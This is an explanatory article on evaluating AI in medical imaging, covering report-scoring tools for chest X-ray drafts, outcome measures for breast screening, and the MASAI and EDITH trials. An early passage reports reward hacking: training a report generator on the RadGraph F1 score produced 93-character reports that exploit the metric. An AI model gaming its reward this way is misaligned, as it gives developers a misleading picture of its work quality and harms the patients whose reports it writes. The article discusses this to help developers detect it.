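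Radiologists checked RadMatch more directly by reviewing its decisions on 60 studies, 20 each. They confirmed 98.5% of its matches and 93.6% of the errors it counted. Of 100 errors it labelled significant, they agreed that 75 were, so it tends to overstate how serious errors are. When the same language model simply gave the number of significant errors in a single step, its counts agreed with radiologists about as well as RadMatch's did on most test sets. The benefit of RadMatch's longer procedure is that someone can check each decision.

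A reward can be hacked even when it agrees highly with radiologists. RadGraph F1 had a τ of 0.41 to 0.64 with radiologists' error counts on ReXVal, yet training on it still produced the 93-character reports. Reinforcement learning searches for drafts that exploit the score, and a test set doesn't include drafts written to do that. Developers should therefore check the reward against radiologists' error counts again on drafts from the trained model, and stop training if the reward keeps rising while those counts don't improve.

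### Old reports as references

All these scores treat a past report as the truth, so they have the same gaps as labels taken from reports. The large rating study mentioned earlier found faults in radiologists' own reports, and a model that reproduced its reference reports perfectly would repeat those faults.

Some reference reports contain statements that no model could derive from the image. Radiologists often compare an X-ray with an earlier one, but many models receive only the current image. Chen and colleagues list this as a flaw in their training data. They show a draft by an older model that begins "as compared to the previous radiograph there is no relevant change". A reward based on word overlap encourages such sentences, because they are often right and the reference report often contains them.

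Reference reports also omit some findings. RadMatch treats a finding that the reference doesn't mention as absent, so it penalises a model for reporting a correct finding that the radiologist overlooked or thought too minor to report. A panel of radiologists could re-read the images on which the draft and the reference disagree, as the reviewers did in LungIMPACT. This would be too expensive for every training image but feasible for a test set.

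### Editing time and errors that survive review

A draft is valuable if it saves the radiologist time without leaving more errors in the signed report. It should often be compared with a normal template, a standard text that a radiologist edits, rather than with a blank page. Corbière and colleagues compared models with a fixed template that was the same for every patient. On MIMIC-CXR, the best model left 2.08 significant errors per report, compared with 2.53 for the template. Across three chest X-ray collections, 6 of 30 combinations of model and collection beat the template. On CT, 38 of 41 combinations were significantly worse than the template because the models added more unsupported findings than correct ones. One CT model, Merlin, reported a hysterectomy in 86% of the scans whose reference report described a prostate.

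The references can't account for most of the CT result. Even in the most favourable case, a model would equal the template on two of the collections only if 43% to 69% of its unsupported findings were acceptable.

Errors also differ in how much work they take to correct. A radiologist can delete an invented hysterectomy in seconds, but has to search the whole image to notice that the draft omits a nodule. Omissions may therefore be more likely to remain after review, since the British mammography readers found fewer cancers when the software had left them unmarked. If each draft contains two significant errors and the radiologist corrects 95% of them, about one signed report in ten still contains an error from the draft. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many errors the same radiologist would make without a draft.

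In the Singapore test of drafted reports described earlier, radiologists spent a median of 12 seconds re-reading a normal X-ray they had already reported. That leaves little time to search an image for something the draft omits. Corbière and colleagues note that a draft having fewer errors than a template does not yet show that it saves time, and they call for a study that measures reading and editing time.

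A hospital could run such a study by providing drafts for a random half of its X-rays, timing every report and having independent experts check a sample of the signed reports from both groups. The sample should include reports where the radiologist accepted the draft unchanged. Developers could also base a reward on records of radiologists' edits, which would be closer to clinical use than similarity to old reports. But a reward for fewer edits would rise if radiologists stopped checking the drafts, so developers would also need the experts' error counts.

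## Patient outcomes as the measure in breast screening

Even an expert's count of the errors in a report doesn't show whether patients end up healthier. Breast screening lets researchers get closer to measuring that, because programmes invite the same women every few years and cancer registries record the cancers diagnosed between rounds. Screening aims to prevent deaths from breast cancer with as little unnecessary treatment as possible. Deaths take so long to count that trials rely on surrogate outcomes, which researchers can measure sooner and expect to predict the benefit. The table starts with the measure furthest from that benefit.

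| Measure | When it is known | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected | Weeks to months after the screen | Counts harmless cancers as successes |
| Detected cancers of a dangerous type or stage | The same, once pathologists have examined the tumour | Type and stage only predict danger, and later treatment might have worked as well |
| Interval cancers | After two years in Sweden, three in Britain | Leaves out overdiagnosis, and a cancer found sooner may still be fatal |
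| Deaths from breast cancer | Ten years or more | Few trials are large enough, and treatment changes in the meantime |

The interval cancer rate is a better guide to patient outcomes than the detection rate because it counts the cancers that screening most needs to catch. Interval cancers tend to be larger and of higher grade than cancers found at screening, according to *A comparison of tumour characteristics of screen-detected and interval cancers*.

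Most trials of AI are too small to detect an effect on deaths. Britain screens about 2.1 million women a year and so prevents about 1,300 deaths, according to figures in a Xinhua news story by Zhang (2026), *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*. That is about one death prevented for every 1,600 women screened. If AI increased this benefit by a tenth, it would prevent one more death per 16,000 women, or about three in a trial with 53,000 women in its AI group, which is a smaller difference than chance alone would produce.

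### More cancers found, no deaths prevented

Suppose a programme screens 10,000 women and finds 50 cancers, and five of those 50 women die of the disease within ten years. With AI, radiologists find 64 cancers in the same women. Eight of the 14 extra cancers would never have caused symptoms. The other six would have been found at the next screen, when treatment would have worked just as well. Detection rises by 28%, but the same five women die, and eight women are treated unnecessarily. Ten-year survival among diagnosed women also rises, from 90% (45 of 50) to 92% (59 of 64), because the group now includes more women who were never going to die of their cancer.

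A false positive is usually discovered within weeks, when further tests find no cancer. An overdiagnosis goes uncorrected because the biopsy does show cancer, and once the woman is treated, nobody can learn whether the tumour would have harmed her. Researchers can only estimate how common overdiagnosis is by comparing populations, and their estimates differ widely. A study of more than 57,000 women in the British programme estimated it at 3.7% of cancers found at screening, as Allegretto reports in *Breast cancer overdiagnosis rates are low in mammography screening*. A 2017 study by Jørgensen and colleagues estimated it at a third and found no fall in advanced tumours, according to AuntMinnie's *Cochrane group again takes aim at breast screening*, which also describes the objections of prominent breast radiologists.

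The argument is older than AI. In 2012, Bleyer and Welch found that American screening had greatly increased diagnoses of early cancer but only marginally reduced advanced cancer. The radiologist Daniel Kopans called on the *New England Journal of Medicine* to withdraw their paper, according to AuntMinnie's *Kopans calls for withdrawal of NEJM mammo paper* (2014). Both sides accept that a screening programme should reduce advanced disease, and detection counts can't show whether it does.

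### What a biopsy label leaves out

A model trained on biopsy results learns the probability that an image x shows cancer of any kind:

P(cancer | x) = P(dangerous cancer | x) + P(harmless cancer | x).

The training loss depends only on the sum of harmless and dangerous cancers, because both have the same label. Swapping the two throughout the training data would change neither the labels nor the trained model.

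Suppose one mammogram shows a cluster of calcium specks with a 60% chance of being cancer (50% harmless, 10% dangerous), and another shows a faint mass with a 30% chance (5% harmless, 25% dangerous). The model ranks the specks first because they are more likely to be cancer, although the mass is 2.5 times as likely to be life-threatening.

A comparison of two versions of the software Transpara suggests that the choice of measure matters in practice. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, the newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that Norwegian radiologists had detected at screening, up from 87.1% with the older version. The share of interval cancers given the top score barely changed, at 44.5% with the newer version and 45.0% with the older one. The model had improved mainly on cancers that radiologists were already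 finding.

A developer could use the pathologist's findings to label each cancer by type, train the model to predict each type separately, and combine the predictions as

score = v₁ × P(type 1 | x) + v₂ × P(type 2 | x) + …,

where each v is the value of finding that type early. If v is 1 for the dangerous type and 0.1 for the harmless one, the specks score 0.15 and the mass 0.255, which reverses their order. As with other error costs, the weights can come after training. But pathologists can't identify harmless cancers with certainty, so type and grade would still be proxies, and rare types would provide few training images.

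Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, suggest taking type, stage and grade into account when counting the cancers that AI misses. They are wary of the proposal by Fan and colleagues (2025) to assign explicit values to outcomes, because such values are hard to define and justify. The difficulty is real, but counting every cancer equally also assigns values to outcomes.

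Interval cancers could also serve as labels for the mammogram taken before the diagnosis. This would add more dangerous cancers to the training data, though many leave no visible trace on that mammogram, so even perfect reading would miss them. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) reports that radiologists who re-read 119 Swiss cases found no abnormality in 69%. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, a review of 46 cases, 41% showed nothing in hindsight, and AI marked the right place in 35%.

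Risk models predict cancers that may not exist yet. In 2025 the FDA authorised Clarity Breast, which estimates a woman's five-year risk from a mammogram. The family doctor Kenny Lin, quoted in *Even if AI can improve breast cancer risk prediction* (Schwitzer, 2026), objects that the drugs available to high-risk women have reduced breast cancer diagnoses in trials but not deaths. A more accurate prediction may therefore bring no benefit if doctors have no effective way to act on it.

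### The MASAI trial

The Swedish MASAI trial is the strongest test so far of AI in breast screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, its researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to AI-supported reading or standard reading by two radiologists. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*.

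Transpara scored each mammogram in the AI group, and only the 7.2% with the top score of 10 had a second reader. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists were supposed to read the mammogram before turning the marks on. They could see the score from the start. The researchers wanted the score to influence radiologists, so that they would recall fewer healthy women with low scores and overlook fewer cancers among women with high ones. Radiologists were told to recall anyone in roughly the top 1% of scores unless the finding was obviously false. They recalled only 38.9% of these women, so they were still using their own judgement.

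The interval cancer results come from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published in January 2026.

| | With AI | Standard | Ratio of rates (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 | |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 | 0.56 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 | 1.08 (0.99–1.17) |
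| False positives | 772 | 765 | 1.01 (0.91–1.11) |
| Cancers detected | 338 | 262 | 1.29 (1.09–1.51) |
| – invasive | 270 | 217 | 1.24 (1.04–1.48) |
| – in situ (not yet invasive) | 68 | 45 | 1.51 (1.03–2.19) |
| – stage 2 or higher | 73 | 76 | 0.96 (0.69–1.32) |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 | 0.88 (0.65–1.18) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% | |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% | |

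Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost no change in false positives. Older detection aids for mammography did not achieve similar results.

The researchers designed the trial to show non-inferiority, meaning that the new method isn't worse than the old one by more than a margin chosen in advance, which was 20% for interval cancers. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so the trial narrowly met its aim, but it did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. The 12% difference comes from 82 cases against 93, and a trial would need about a million women to have a good chance of confirming a difference of that size.

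The interval cancers in the AI group also looked less dangerous. Thirty-eight were larger than 2 cm, compared with 48 in the standard group, and 43 were of the more aggressive subtypes, compared with 59. Gommers and colleagues present these counts descriptively, and differences this small could be due to chance.

Sensitivity did rise significantly (p = 0.031), but overdiagnosis can raise it too. The trial calculated sensitivity as

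cancers detected at screening / (cancers detected at screening + interval cancers).

With the same 93 interval cancers as the standard group, the AI group would still have had a sensitivity of 78.4% (338/431). About two thirds of the improvement in sensitivity therefore comes from finding more cancers at screening, and would remain even if all the extra cancers were harmless.

### Earlier diagnosis or overdiagnosis

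Counting both interval cancers and those found at screening, there were 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the standard group. Randomisation makes it unlikely that women in the AI group already had many more cancers. Most of the 65 additional cancers must therefore be ones that AI-supported reading found earlier, or ones that would otherwise never have been found. Any method that finds cancer earlier will produce some excess.

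The types of cancer found are somewhat reassuring about overdiagnosis. Each group had three low-grade in situ cancers, which are especially likely to be harmless. More than half of the additional in situ cancers were high-grade. Radiologists with AI also found 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive subtype, compared with six without AI. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* concludes that the additional cancers suggest a benefit rather than overdiagnosis.

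Other figures are less reassuring. Of the 53 additional invasive cancers, 33 were grade I, which usually grows most slowly, and only six were grade III. Radiologists with AI also found fewer invasive lobular cancers (31 against 40), a type that is often hard to see and more likely to appear between screens, though the difference could be due to chance.

The nearly equal numbers of stage 2 cancers don't show whether AI found the additional cancers early or whether those cancers were harmless. The researchers randomised women after the mammogram, so AI could not have prevented a tumour from reaching stage 2 by that point. The next screening round would be more informative, because if AI found the additional cancers early, radiologists should then find fewer cancers in the AI group, especially advanced ones. They would see no such fall if the additional cancers were harmless.

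### Ruling out mammograms without a human reading

In MASAI, at least one radiologist read every mammogram. A rule-out system would let the software clear low-scoring mammograms by itself and defer the rest to radiologists, with these roles fixed in advance. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian simulation in which AI triage would cut human reading by about 70% and miss 2.7% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening. The 2.7% doesn't account for cancers that radiologists might otherwise have missed but could find when they have fewer mammograms to read and a higher proportion of cancers among them.

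Bernstein and colleagues' framework counts both. They applied Mirai, an open-source model, to 114,229 mammograms from one American centre, where 864 women had a cancer diagnosis within a year. For each possible threshold, the framework starts with the cancers among the mammograms that the software would rule out. It then removes those that radiologists had missed anyway, because ruling them out changes nothing. What remains is the number of cancers lost. The net loss is

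cancers lost − g × H,

where H is the number of cancers that radiologists had missed among the mammograms they would still read, and g is the share of these that they would now find. Nobody has measured g. The table uses 30%, which is the researchers' main illustration.

| | Threshold 0.05 | Threshold 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms ruled out | 41,127 (36%) | 85,220 (75%) |
| Cancers among them | 49 | 223 |
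| – also missed by radiologists | 19 | 82 |
| – found by radiologists, so lost | 30 | 141 |
| Missed cancers among the other mammograms (H) | 129 | 66 |
| Cancers gained if g is 30% | 39 | 20 |
| Net loss | −9 | 121 |
| Healthy women spared a recall | 2,444 | 5,803 |

Bernstein and colleagues describe the lower threshold as causing no additional missed cancers, and by their formula the hospital even finds nine more. But this depends entirely on g, the share of previously missed cancers that readers now find. If g is zero, the hospital misses 30 more cancers, and g must be at least 23% for it to break even. At the higher threshold, there would be a net loss of 75 cancers even if readers found all 66 they used to miss. Moving from the lower threshold to the higher one means missing about one more cancer for every 340 readings saved.

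The higher threshold has the best Youden index, and Bernstein and colleagues call it "mathematically optimal" in their abstract. As with alerts, using that index implies a judgement about harm. With cancer in 0.76% of mammograms, the index gives one cancer ruled out the same weight as 131 unnecessary readings. At half a minute each, those readings would take a radiologist about an hour and lead to about nine needless recalls. A hospital might accept ruling out a harmless cancer to avoid them, but surely not a lethal one, and the main analysis counts both the same. The researchers also ran a version restricted to invasive cancers, which is a step towards separating the two.

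A missed cancer isn't always fatal, because the woman may notice a lump in time or be diagnosed at the next screen. To measure the harm, a trial would have to rule out mammograms and follow the women they came from. The framework can show a hospital which thresholds are too risky to test, but it can't replace that trial.

### The dispute over adoption

The case for adoption doesn't require AI to reduce interval cancers, because a programme short of radiologists benefits if outcomes are no worse and radiologists do 44% fewer readings. Kristina Lång, who led MASAI, said the trial had demonstrated "clinical safety, accuracy and effectiveness", according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Many Swedish regions have already begun to use AI in screening. In *why all mammograms should incorporate*, the cardiologist Eric Topol goes further and argues for AI in every mammogram,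 based largely on MASAI.

Other programmes have had similar results. In PRAIM, a German study of 463,094 women, radiologists who used AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women and those who didn't found 5.7, according to *PRAIM Studie*. In Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 while false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. Neither study was randomised, and the German radiologists chose when to use the software. These studies make it less likely that MASAI's higher detection rate was peculiar to its four Swedish sites but, as with MASAI, it is uncertain how much of the extra detection was overdiagnosis.

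Most reasons for caution concern what MASAI didn't cover. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026), Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, praised the trial but pointed out that it took place in one country with one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and did not assess long-term outcomes or cost-effectiveness. MASAI also tested only version 1.7 of Transpara, so its results may not apply to updated versions.

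The time saved may also be less than 44%, because that figure covers only the reading of screening mammograms. Radiologists also assess the women they recall, and the number of meetings to discuss difficult cases rose slightly, from 1,958 to 2,023. At half a minute per reading, the 48,444 fewer readings in MASAI would have saved about 400 hours over 20 months, although a routine reading may take longer than that. The Royal College of Radiologists warns in *Real potential but not a quick fix* that AI-assisted screening won't meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

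MASAI supports adopting AI to reduce reading time in programmes that resemble Sweden's, provided they monitor interval cancers. It doesn't justify promising women that AI will save more lives, or letting software clear mammograms without a radiologist. Topol's recommendation also goes beyond the trial's evidence, because one radiologist reads each mammogram in the United States, so there is no second reading to eliminate. AI might still help there by finding more cancers, but the case for using it would then depend on whether those cancers are clinically important.

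### EDITH

Britain is running its own trial before deciding. EDITH began in Cambridgeshire in November 2026 and will invite nearly 700,000 women, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The plan, registered as ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK* (2025), divides clinic days at about 30 centres among three ways of reading:

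- Two human readers, as now.
- One human reader, with AI in place of the second.
- AI first, followed by one reader if the likelihood of cancer is low and two if it is high.

The researchers randomly assign one AI product to each centre, so the results won't depend on a single manufacturer as MASAI's did. A separate study will compare the products' accuracy on the same mammograms, both overall and by age, ethnicity and breast density.

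EDITH's two main outcomes are detection and recall. The researchers will regard one additional cancer detected per 1,000 women as clinically meaningful, a figure they took from MASAI, and will accept up to two additional recalls per 1,000. They will do the main analysis before data on interval cancers are available. As in the example of 10,000 women above, EDITH could therefore meet its detection target without preventing a death.

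The later results will be more informative. The researchers will follow the women through screening records and cancer registries for another four years, according to the University of Warwick's *Early Detection using Information Technology in Health (EDITH)*. They will count interval cancers over three years and cancers found at the next screen, and record the size, type and grade of the cancers detected. With about 220,000 women in each group and the interval cancer rates seen in MASAI, the confidence interval for the ratio would run from about 0.76 to 1.02, just too wide to confirm a 12% reduction. Three years of follow-up should add cases and narrow that range.

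Recruitment continues until November 2028, so the three-year count can't be complete before late 2031. Zhang reports that the NHS will change its practice only if AI-assisted reading proves as safe and effective as the current method. If the NHS decides on the main analysis alone, it will know how many more cancers AI finds but not whether fewer women develop cancer between screens.
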